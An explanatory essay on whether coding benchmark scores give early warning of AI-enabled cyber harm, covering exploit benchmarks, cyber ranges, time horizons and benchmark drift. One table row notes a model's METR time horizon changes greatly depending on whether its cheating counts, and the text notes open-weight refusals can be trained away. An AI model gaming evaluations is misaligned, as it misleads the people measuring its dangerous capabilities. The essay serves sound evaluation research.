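# General coding benchmarks as leading indicators of real-world cyber harm

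## What a leading indicator of cyber harm would have to do

General coding benchmarks are fixed sets of ordinary programming tasks that researchers use to score large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Scores have climbed steeply. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best model repaired 1.96% of the faults it was given in real software. By February 2026, the best score on a cleaned-up and somewhat easier selection of the same tasks had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

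A model that writes software well might also help someone break into it. Some AI companies therefore treat coding scores as an early warning of dangerous hacking ability. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes software engineering among the general skills whose benchmarks serve as "leading indicators". The term comes from economics, where it has a fairly exact meaning and a long record that includes some failures.

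### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists call the number of building permits a leading indicator because it tends to fall before the economy does. Builders apply for permits before they hire anyone or pour concrete. Payroll employment is a coincident indicator because it moves with the economy. The average time people spend out of work is a lagging indicator because it changes direction only after the economy has.

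The Conference Board, a business research group, took over the official US business cycle indexes in 1995. Its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* gives six tests for a candidate data series. The series must follow the business cycle, keep the same timing from one cycle to the next, have timing that makes economic sense, rest on reliable data, move smoothly enough to read, and be published promptly. No single series fully passes all six, so the Board combines ten into one leading index.

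A leading indicator of harm from hacking has to meet four requirements. It has to change before the harm does. The lead has to be long enough for people to use. The indicator has to miss few real rises in harm and raise few false alarms. And there has to be a reason for the lead that will still hold in a few years.

Even whether coding scores rise before cyber harm does is hard to establish. Economists can compare the dates when building permits and output peaked, because both rise and fall. The best coding score so far can never fall, so a lead would have to be found in sudden jumps or changes of pace, and a few years of scores contain few of those.

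The useful lead time depends on the response to the warning. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, want a warning at least a year ahead, because banks have a year to comply when regulators raise their capital requirements. They also set a limit of five years, because regulators who restrain a boom too early lose support. The published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), finds that one measure of debt performs best at long range and another at short range, so the choice of indicator depends on how much notice people need. In computer security, a company can block an abusive account in minutes, while a water utility may need years to replace old control equipment.

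A stricter warning rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more events. The Conference Board checked the old rule of thumb that three straight monthly falls in its leading index signal a recession. Its table lists thirteen such runs between 1959 and 2000, four of them false alarms. Waiting for a fourth fall removed two of the false alarms, but the Board could tie runs that long to only three of the period's six recessions. More recently, The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022) forecast a recession starting around the end of 2022 or early 2023. None came, and in February 2024 the Board announced that the index no longer pointed to one.

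How many false alarms are too many? That depends on what people do when the alarm goes off, and Drehmann and Juselius work out the terms of the trade. Let p be the chance of a crisis, C its cost, s the share of that cost which a precaution would save, and R the cost of the precaution. Making the alarm more sensitive catches more crises and also flags more quiet periods by mistake. It pays to go on as long as each extra percentage point of quiet periods wrongly flagged brings at least

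(1 − p)/p × R/(sC − R)

extra percentage points of crises caught. Put in some invented figures: a one-in-ten chance of crisis, a saving of 20, and a precaution that costs 1. The answer is about 0.47, so two points of false alarms are a fair price for one point of detection. If the precaution costs 10 instead, the answer is 9, and only a very accurate alarm is worth having. A coding score that triggers a week of extra security testing can be a rather poor indicator and still earn its keep. A score that decides whether a company releases a model at all has to be much better.

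There should also be a reason why the indicator leads. Builders need permits before they can start work, so permits will come first in the next cycle as they did in the last. Without a reason like this, a lead seen in past data may not continue.

### What the benchmarks test

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the public records of open-source software projects. One task comes from a bug in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Django checks that a new username contains only letters, digits and a few other characters. Grosse reported, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, that names ending in an invisible line break also pass. The cause was a dollar sign in the pattern used to check names. Programmers use the sign to mark the end of the text, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break. Grosse identified the two checks at fault and suggested a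 replacement.

A model attempting this task receives the bug report and Django's full code from before the repair. It has to find the relevant lines and submit a change. A program then applies the change and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. The first set fails on the old code and must pass on the new code. In this case, those tests enter a name that ends in a line break and check that Django rejects it. The second set passed before the change and must still pass, which shows that the repair has broken nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Django's own programmers fixed the bug by replacing the dollar sign with a stricter symbol in two lines.

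Many tasks are larger than that. In the full set of 2,294, the software averages 438,000 lines and the human repair adds or removes about 33. But the selection that became the industry standard, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, and most of them are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that human reviewers rated 39% as less than fifteen minutes' work for an experienced engineer and another 52% as less than an hour. Nearly half come from Django alone. A high score therefore shows that a model can find its way around a large body of code and mend a small, well-described fault in it. (Some other coding benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench, are further from an engineer's daily work: the model writes solutions to self-contained puzzles from scratch.)

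In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model has to find a system's flaws without being told what they are. *Cybench*, by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, collects forty of these tasks from hacking competitions. In one, the model gets a website's code and a running copy of the site. The code contains a leaked password and a faulty login check, and the model has to find both and use them to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", which proves that it succeeded. The fastest human teams took two minutes to solve the easiest task and almost 25 hours to solve the hardest.

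A cyber range replaces the single puzzle with a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Ranges are the most realistic of the three kinds of test, but they still differ considerably from a real attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the networks are small and undefended, and that the model starts with access to them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding live defenders who can notice an intruder and respond.

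### What counts as harm

Offensive cyber harm covers intrusion into computer systems, theft of data or money, extortion (typically by locking a victim's files or threatening to publish them) and disruption of services. For each of these, it is possible to count at least attempts, successes and losses. If a criminal sends a million fraudulent emails, that could count as a million attempts or as one. Forty recipients might give up their passwords. One of those passwords might open a hospital's network, and that case might account for nearly all the money lost.

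Anyone who claims that coding scores lead cyber harm has to say whether they lead attempts, successful attacks or losses, because the three can move differently. If AI made phishing emails easier to write, attempts would jump, but successful attacks might fall if mail filters improved in the same year. The year's losses would still depend mostly on whether a hospital was among the victims.

Many of the available statistics count vulnerabilities, the software faults that attackers exploit. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of them. Some of Django's other checks, most seriously the one for email addresses, once had the same trouble with the dollar sign as the username check. Django's developers treated this as a vulnerability because it gave attackers a possible way to insert false headers. The entry is CVE-2015-5144, and Miggo's *CVE-2015-5144*, a security company's page on the flaw,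 traces it to the dollar sign. The developers recorded the username fault as an ordinary bug. The two faults are almost the same as code but differ in what an intruder could do with them, and SWE-bench doesn't test whether a model can recognize that difference.

A CVE entry records that a vulnerability exists but does not show that anyone has exploited it. Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) include only those that attackers are confirmed to have used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one such list, and the security company VulnCheck keeps another.

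Security professionals also distinguish vulnerabilities by timing. A zero-day is exploited before the software's maker knows about it, so no patch exists. An n-day is exploited after it has become public, often against users who have not installed the patch. This difference affects what a coding score could warn of, because an attacker with an n-day starts from someone else's description of the flaw, much as a model does on SWE-bench, while an attacker who wants a zero-day has to find the flaw first.

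### From score to statistic

For a coding score to foretell a published figure on cyber harm, skill at programming has to carry over into skill at hacking. Attackers have to get access to a skilled model and choose to use it. Their use has to produce attacks that would otherwise not have happened, or would have done less damage. Finally, somebody has to notice those attacks and report them. The chain runs:

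coding score → hacking skill → attackers' access and use → attacks → recorded statistic

The indicator fails if any arrow in the chain breaks. If a company lets only a few vetted customers use its best model, scores can rise with no effect on attacks. A rise in attacks can also go unrecorded in the statistic because victims pay ransoms and keep quiet. Partial breaks compound, so if each of the four arrows hypothetically passed on a rise 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 40% of the time.

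Delays cause a similar problem if they vary. A steady lag of twelve months would be fine, even welcome. But suppose attackers get access to a new model's abilities zero to six months after its score appears, take one to twelve months to put them to use, and have their attacks reported one to twelve months after that. The total delay would then range from two to thirty months. Coding scores might jump several more times before recorded harm did, and nobody could tell which jump in scores corresponded to the jump in harm.

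The reporting delay also makes the lead look longer than it is. If a score rises in January, attacks follow in March and the figures come out in December, a chart that dates the attacks by when the figures were published shows eleven months of warning, although defenders had only two.

### The case for and against coding scores

General coding benchmarks are cheap to score because software marks the answers. Companies publish results with new models every few months, and anyone can look them up, whereas figures on attacks come late and incomplete. There is also reason to expect a lasting connection between coding scores and cyber harm. An exploit, which an attacker uses to turn a vulnerability into access, is usually a program, and finding a fault to exploit often takes the same patient reading of unfamiliar code that SWE-bench requires.

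The first argument against using SWE-bench as a leading indicator of cyber harm is that it leaves out much of what an intrusion involves. A model on SWE-bench fixes a bug that someone else has found, in code it can read, with no opponent. An intruder often has no access to the code, has to avoid detection, and may not need an exploit at all if a stolen password is enough.

The fact that coding and hacking both draw on programming also doesn't show that coding skill comes first. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been growing at close to the pace that METR, a research non-profit, measured for software tasks. Similar growth rates don't settle which skill comes first, but they give no sign that coding does. If the two rise together, a coding score is a coincident indicator of hacking skill, and any lead over actual harm has to come from the time attackers take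 to get hold of a capable model and put it to work. A direct test of hacking would then give the same advance warning, without depending on the link between coding and hacking skill.

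## How closely coding scores track hacking scores

Coding tests and hacking tests overlap. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, lists CyberGym among its coding benchmarks, next to SWE-bench Verified. In CyberGym, a hacking test, a model gets a description of a real vulnerability that has since been fixed and has to write an input that crashes the old version of the software but not the fixed one. *CyberGym* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, acknowledges that it "can be seen as a coding benchmark".

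Coding and hacking tests both require a model to read unfamiliar code, guess where it goes wrong, run the program, study the failure and try again. The model must also use programmers' tools well and keep track of a long task. A company that trains a model to debug better for its paying programmers will therefore make it better at much of hacking too. The tests differ in scope, however. SWE-bench repairs are often local, according to *CyberGym*, whose own tasks require reasoning across the whole codebase.

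### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The research group Epoch AI separates two skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means using a known weakness to do something unauthorized, such as running code of the attacker's choice. Spotting the misplaced dollar sign in Django's email check was vulnerability discovery, while getting a Django site to send out false headers would have required exploit development.

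SWE-bench is closer to vulnerability discovery, because the model starts from a symptom and has to find the cause. It has no real counterpart to exploitation, which involves making software do something its designers ruled out, often despite defenses they added to prevent it.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues found in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that a model can be much better at one of the two skills than the other. The researchers work with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They tested models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets the vulnerable engine and the patch, so it does not have to find the flaw. ExploitBench then counts how many of 16 capabilities the model gains on the way to full control. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and models released after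 it got any further. Only Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026, reliably escaped the walled-off memory meant to contain such flaws. It also ran code of its own choosing in 21 of the 41 cases, which no other model did even once under the same conditions.

AI models' ability to find vulnerabilities seems to have come earlier than their ability to exploit them. Epoch AI cites a startup, AISLE, which reports that even small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already checked it with several other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, a minor one. But Epoch AI knows of no benchmark that still distinguishes the best models by how well they find vulnerabilities in source code. Published hacking scores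 therefore mostly measure exploitation, which SWE-bench resembles less than it resembles discovery.

Long operations were another weak spot until recently. Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security tasks, gave GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, a set of self-contained problems in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of that model, it solved 80% of them on average but completed nothing on CyScenarioBench, where a model has to combine such steps into a whole network intrusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called the successor "the most capable agentic coding model to date", but Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of the successor also records no completed scenarios. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes these failures to models losing track of the network, drifting from their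 plan and failing to change course at a dead end. By June 2026, however, Epoch AI listed CyScenarioBench completion rates of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5.

Coding and hacking scores are both weak evidence of how well a model can avoid detection. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from about May 2026, quotes AISI's warning that even its cyber ranges don't penalize actions that would trigger security alerts.

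### Correlations across models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many benchmarks presented as measures of AI safety really measure general ability. They used the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general tests, in areas such as school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to put them all on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they compared the models' ranking on that benchmark with their ranking by capabilities score, using Spearman's correlation. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

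Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, a test of knowledge that could help with cyberattacks, had a correlation of 86.0% with models' general ability. Ren and colleagues report the figure as −86.0% because they inverted the accuracy so that a higher score would mean a safer model. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

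The correlation for the exploitation test in CyberSecEval 2, a suite of security tests, was −50.3%, but its sign is harder to interpret. The appendix calls the metric "vulnerability detection rate" and mentions inverting scores only for WMDP. If higher scores mean safer models on this test too, more capable models were moderately better at exploitation. If the figure uses the plain detection rate, they were worse, which would be strange. The first reading seems more likely, but even then the link is much weaker than for knowledge.

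A bigger problem with citing these figures for coding is that none of the twelve general tests is a programming test. The models also ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and almost any two skills will correlate across a range that wide. Safety decisions usually concern a few similar leading models, and correlations tend to be lower within such a group.

For newer models, no direct correlation between coding and hacking scores seems to be public. Some studies come near it:

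- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten common benchmarks.
- *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds 79.4% on a more recent set of leading models.
- *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looks only at cybersecurity tasks and finds 95%, though with just ten models.

Suppose coding and hacking scores both depend on the common factor as strongly as the average benchmark in *One Capability or Many?*, and have nothing else in common. Their correlation would be about 0.79. That is high, but a guess at a model's hacking score based on its coding score would still be off by about 61% as much as a guess made without it (the square root of 1 − 0.79²). The coding score would not help predict which of two models with similar general ability is better at hacking, because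 by assumption the two scores have only general ability in common.

Coding and hacking scores probably share something beyond general ability, because coding is partly distinct from general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis by Burnham that found a second, smaller component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. Coding is also more than one skill. *DevBench* (2026) compared six types of programming task across nine models and six programming languages, and the correlations between types ranged from 0.16 to 0.74. Some coding tests may correlate less with each other than with a hacking test.

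### Putting different tests on one scale

Correlations need models that have all taken the same tests, and hacking benchmarks rarely oblige. Developers report results on different ones, and old ones fall out of use. Epoch AI gets around this with a method from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

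expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

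Epoch AI uses a program to find the values of C, D and α that best fit a large table of scores with many gaps. Most models have been tested on several benchmarks, so the overlapping results put all the models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI set that scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The best general score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

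Epoch AI built its Cyber-ECI by applying a version of this method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It then compared new models with a straight-line trend that began in early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). At the general index's pace, 7 months is about 8 points, which would raise a score from 50% to about 84% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI.

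Much of the lead came from a few demanding tests: ExploitBench, AISI's ranges, the smart-contract test SCONE-bench, and ExploitGym, which requires working exploits for 898 real vulnerabilities. On ExploitGym, Cheng and colleagues count 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6. Scores on older tests such as Cybench were already close to the maximum. The jump is real, but its size depends on which benchmarks are included.

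Plotting Epoch AI's software engineering index next to its cyber index won't show which rose first or which field has grown faster over the years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A chart of the two can still show a sudden jump by one model.

### Whether coding scores jumped too

Coding scores rose with Mythos Preview, but by how much depends heavily on the benchmark. A leap would have alerted someone who watched only those scores that something had changed. The first four rows below come from the blog post and the last from Epoch AI.

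| Measure for Mythos Preview | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI's usual benchmarks (*How good is Mythos?*) | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| General index with SWE-bench Pro and a few others added, SWE-bench Verified removed | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro alone | 3 | not given |
| SWE-bench Verified alone | 10 | not given |
| Cyber-ECI (Epoch AI) | 7 | 3 to 13 |

SWE-bench Verified gave the strongest warning, but the score behind it is probably inflated. Scores had hardly moved for almost a year before Mythos reached 93.9%, which *How good is Mythos?* argues is higher than a model could fairly reach, given how many of the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Pro, a separate and cleaner set of tasks, is the better guide. Mythos's 3-month lead on it is noticeable but not dramatic. GPT-5.5 had a similar lead on the Cyber-ECI, and OpenAI released that model for general sale.

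The same post puts the lead in hacking at less than a month, which would mean that coding jumped more than hacking did. But it relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and came out before the ExploitBench and ExploitGym results. In AISI's tests, the newer version captured the whole corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and became the first model to complete the industrial range. Epoch AI's larger figure therefore seems more accurate. Hacking probably jumped further than coding, but this isn't certain because the interval for Epoch AI's figure overlaps with the one for general ability.

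Coding scores had the practical advantage of coming out first. Anthropic published them in April with the model's announcement. Cheng and colleagues, who published their results on May 22, say that no public exploit benchmark at the time of the announcement was hard enough for the model. For about six weeks, outsiders had coding scores and Anthropic's own examples, but no good public measure of the model's ability to write exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most.

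Coding scores tracked hacking scores less well in a second case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Yet Astra scored 67.0 and Sol 65.1 on a coding index by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to figures from OpenAI that noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces. On the same firm's general index they were only 0.3 points apart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a higher coding score than either. The jump from 15% to 38% on FrontierCyber may look bigger than it is, because many challenges of similar difficulty can come within reach together, but a 1.9-point rise in coding would not have led anyone to expect it.

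An older forecast shows the same pattern. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* extended existing trends to January 2026. It predicted that models would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, given a serious effort to get the best out of them. The best coding score was slightly below the forecast, at 80.9% in February 2026, while the best Cybench score was well above it, at 82% in November 2025. Anyone who used coding scores to check the forecast would have concluded that AI progress was slightly behind schedule.

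### Cyber and software time horizons

Time horizons allow a comparison in a more familiar unit, time. Researchers record or estimate how long each task takes a human expert and use that time as the task's difficulty. They then fit a curve like Epoch AI's to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes of expert work.

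*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) was an early study of how long a hacking task AI models can complete. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, later ran a larger study with ten security professionals. Clark (2026) quotes it at length in *Import AI 452*.

| Estimate | Tasks | Human times | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, hacking | five sets, half a second to 25 hours | mostly estimates made with AI help | 50% | about 5 months |
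| Lyptus, hacking (from Clark) | seven public sets and a new one of 291 tasks | calibrated by ten professionals | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, hacking | its own set, up to 12 hours | over a third timed, the rest expert estimates | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| METR, software (as AISI calculates it) | software engineering | professional developers | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

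The last two rows are the fairest comparison, since they use the same success rate and cover the same period. The gap between 4.7 and 4.2 months means little, because AISI's cyber figure ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which model is left out.

Even if coding and hacking skills grow at the same pace, coding could be ahead. Peters put the best hacking horizon of mid-2025 at six minutes, a tenth of METR's figure for software. That gap is 3.3 doublings, so at five months per doubling, hacking would reach any given task length about 17 months after coding, which would be a very useful lead.

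Much of the gap may come from how the tasks were timed, however. For the hardest tasks, Peters used the time of the first team to solve them in a competition, and those teams are among the best in the world. METR timed professional developers. If the elite teams were five times as fast as ordinary professionals, the gap would shrink to a factor of two and the lead to five months. Peters also suggests that part of the gap could be real, because one wrong step can ruin an exploit and leave few clues, while a model has more chances to correct itself when writing ordinary code. In a later note, *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters lists further weaknesses, including that all the longer tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles and that each model got only one try.

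The horizon also depends on how much computing a model can use on each task. When Lyptus allowed two million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours. With a higher limit it reached 10.5 hours, as The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, a gain of that size would take about ten months. A lead of 5 or even 17 months is therefore hard to interpret when it comes from comparing two studies with different computing limits.

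Both trends are least certain for the latest models, the ones people worry about most, because neither set of tasks is long enough to measure them. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and without the cap AISI can't calculate horizons. For software tasks, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software market, follows METR's practice of leaving models out of the trend once their 50% horizon passes 16 hours.

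### Why a correlation does not give the order

Coding and hacking scores may rise together because both increase with the amount of computing used in training, much as shoe size and reading ability both increase with age among schoolchildren. If so, the correlation alone would not make coding scores an early warning of hacking ability. Ren and colleagues found that hacking knowledge correlated about as closely with training compute (85.7%) as with general ability (86.0%). AISI reportedly takes a similar view of newer models. According to a summary of its GPT-5.5 evaluation on the blog monkfrom.earth, hacking skill is emerging as a by-product of better reasoning.

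If coding and hacking ability both result from the same training, a new model has both on the day the company finishes it. One score can still appear to lead the other if the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Suppose a single general ability drives both scores and rises 14 points a year. Under Epoch AI's formula, models would then pass 50% on a coding benchmark with a difficulty of 140 a year before they did so on a hacking benchmark with a difficulty of 154. The coding score would look like a leading indicator, but the gap would come entirely from the choice of tasks, and pairing an easy hacking test with a hard coding test would put hacking first. This may be part of why scores on SWE-bench Verified climbed steeply before scores on Cybench, where most models stayed below 25% through late 2024.

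An easier coding test can still give early warning of hacking ability, as long as a common cause continues to drive both scores and the gap in difficulty between the two tests stays constant. But an easier hacking test would give the same warning.

A stronger argument that coding skill comes first is that a model can't exploit code it can't read, so much of hacking requires some coding skill. This was useful to know when models could barely program. All the leading models passed that stage some time ago, and the ExploitBench results suggest that the remaining obstacles are more specific.

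### Specialized training and refusals

Developers can also deliberately improve a model's security skills separately from its coding skills. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of small models with extra training in security. Their security skills improved substantially, but they did 6.5% worse on average than comparable general-purpose models on tests of writing secure code. Secure coding is not the same as general coding, but the result shows that security skills can improve without a matching gain in a programming score. An index like Epoch AI's might not reflect such an improvement either, because Epoch AI notes that highly specialized models may get low general scores despite being very capable in their own field.

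*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that training a model on worked solutions to SWE-bench tasks can raise its SWE-bench score without making it a better programmer. Anyone who took that kind of rise as a warning that the model had become better at hacking would be mistaken.

Safeguards also affect how closely coding scores track hacking scores, because a hacking test measures a model's willingness to help as well as its skill. One part of CyberSecEval 2 measures how often models respond safely to requests for help with cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues found that among models with only basic training, the more capable ones were slightly less safe, with a correlation of −19.6%. Among chat models, the more capable ones were safer, with a correlation of +40.4%, probably because developers had trained them to refuse. Companies also block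 suspicious requests using systems outside the model, as Cheng and colleagues describe for Claude.

A model that codes well can therefore score low on hacking because it refuses the tasks. That low score may accurately reflect what an ordinary customer of the company can get the model to do. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away, so its coding score, which refusals hardly affect, may be a better guide than its hacking score to what it could do.

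## How benchmark scores change meaning over time

Researchers can test whether coding scores rise before cyber harm does only if the scores mean the same thing from year to year, and few benchmarks stay that consistent for long. Testers revise the tasks, allow more computing or more attempts, and improve the software around the model. Models also encounter the answers in training, and the best scores reach a ceiling. These are all forms of measurement drift, in which a score's meaning changes while its name stays the same. Drift causes false alarms when it pushes coding scores up and can hide a real advance when it holds them down.

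### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because the original SWE-bench made models look worse than they were. Some tests rejected correct repairs, and some bug reports were too vague to act on. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three per task, and kept 500. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how SWE-bench Verified scores soon became a regular part of product launches and sales presentations.

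Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Either the models had nearly stopped improving or the benchmark was close to saturation, where the best models score too near the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. The maximum can be well below 100%, because a model can't fairly earn credit on a task whose tests are wrong.

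OpenAI therefore examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Most often, the tests required a detail that the task description left out. For example, the hidden tests for one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, require a function named "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Faults like this make scores too low. A model that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the highest score a model could fairly get.

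Contamination, the presence of tasks or answers in a model's training data, inflates scores. Anyone can read the solutions to SWE-bench tasks in the projects' public records. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, and all three had memorized some of them. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix to Django's username check, including the line numbers and the symbol that replaced the dollar sign. GPT-5.2 showed evidence of contamination on another Django task, whose tests require a setting that the description doesn't ask for. It wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1.

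Contamination helps most on faulty tasks. If the tests require a function name that the bug report doesn't mention, a model that has only read the report will probably fail, but one that remembers the original fix can pass. This may be how scores got past 84%. According to the digital agency Digital Applied (2026), the top reported score by June 2026 was 95.0%, for Claude Fable 5. At that score the model failed 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. It may have guessed what some of the tests required, and the reviewers may have judged others too harshly. Even so, the gain from 84% to 95% is poor evidence of better programming and even weaker evidence of better hacking.

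OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, made the same switch on its public dashboard (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). But the best score on the new benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

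This time the errors could lower scores as well as raise them. One task asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers thought the main problem was tests so shallow that an incomplete repair could pass. Some models had also copied the answer from the project's stored history. OpenAI did not publish the list of broken tasks, as Ganhotra complains, so outsiders cannot easily recalculate the scores without them. Mythos Preview's 3-month lead on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore less certain than it seemed in the spring.

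No single benchmark has become the new standard. In May 2026 a startup, Datacurve, released DeepSWE, with 113 tasks from 91 projects. VentureBeat reported that it separated models that had scored close together on SWE-Bench Pro. Less than four months later, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, six leading models were close together again on a revised version of DeepSWE, with scores between 67.4% and 74.1%. The announcement's coding table also includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and FrontierCode, but neither form of SWE-bench. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is the newest candidate. Working engineers wrote its 100 tasks, and Pigott keeps 76 of them private to limit contamination. The best model so far scores 67.3%.

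### One model, several scores

A benchmark with sound, secret tasks can still give the same model very different scores, depending on how the testers run it and what they count. The table below draws on OpenAI's announcement, The Decoder, R&D World (2026), Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and METR (2026).

| Model | Test | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 88.0% with one attempt | 99.2% with up to four |
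| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench | 84.3% on version 2.1 | 44.5% on version 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex | Artificial Analysis coding index | 65 with SWE-Bench Pro as a component | 76 with DeepSWE in its place |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench, as run by Vals AI | 22.9% if help from other Claude models counts | 10.7% if it doesn't |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's 50% time horizon | 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure | over 270 hours if it counts as success |

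Allowing more attempts raises the score. For its capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI counts a task as solved if the model would succeed at least once in twelve attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time would pass 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²), assuming the attempts are independent. The 72% figure is the better guide to danger for targets where an attacker can retry unnoticed. The 10% figure is better where the first failure sets off an alarm, because the attacker may not get a second try.

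Better agent software also raises scores. An agent is the program that lets a model open files, run commands and read the results. Digital Applied found that the same model's score varied by 5.2 points across three agents. It also found that 99 of the 100 entries on a popular leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified came from the models' own developers, who are free to choose a favourable agent. The benchmark's official leaderboard avoids this by running every model with the same simple agent. Willison (2026) welcomed a new round of these results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Using one simple agent makes models easier to compare, but the scores probably understate what a skilled user could achieve with them.

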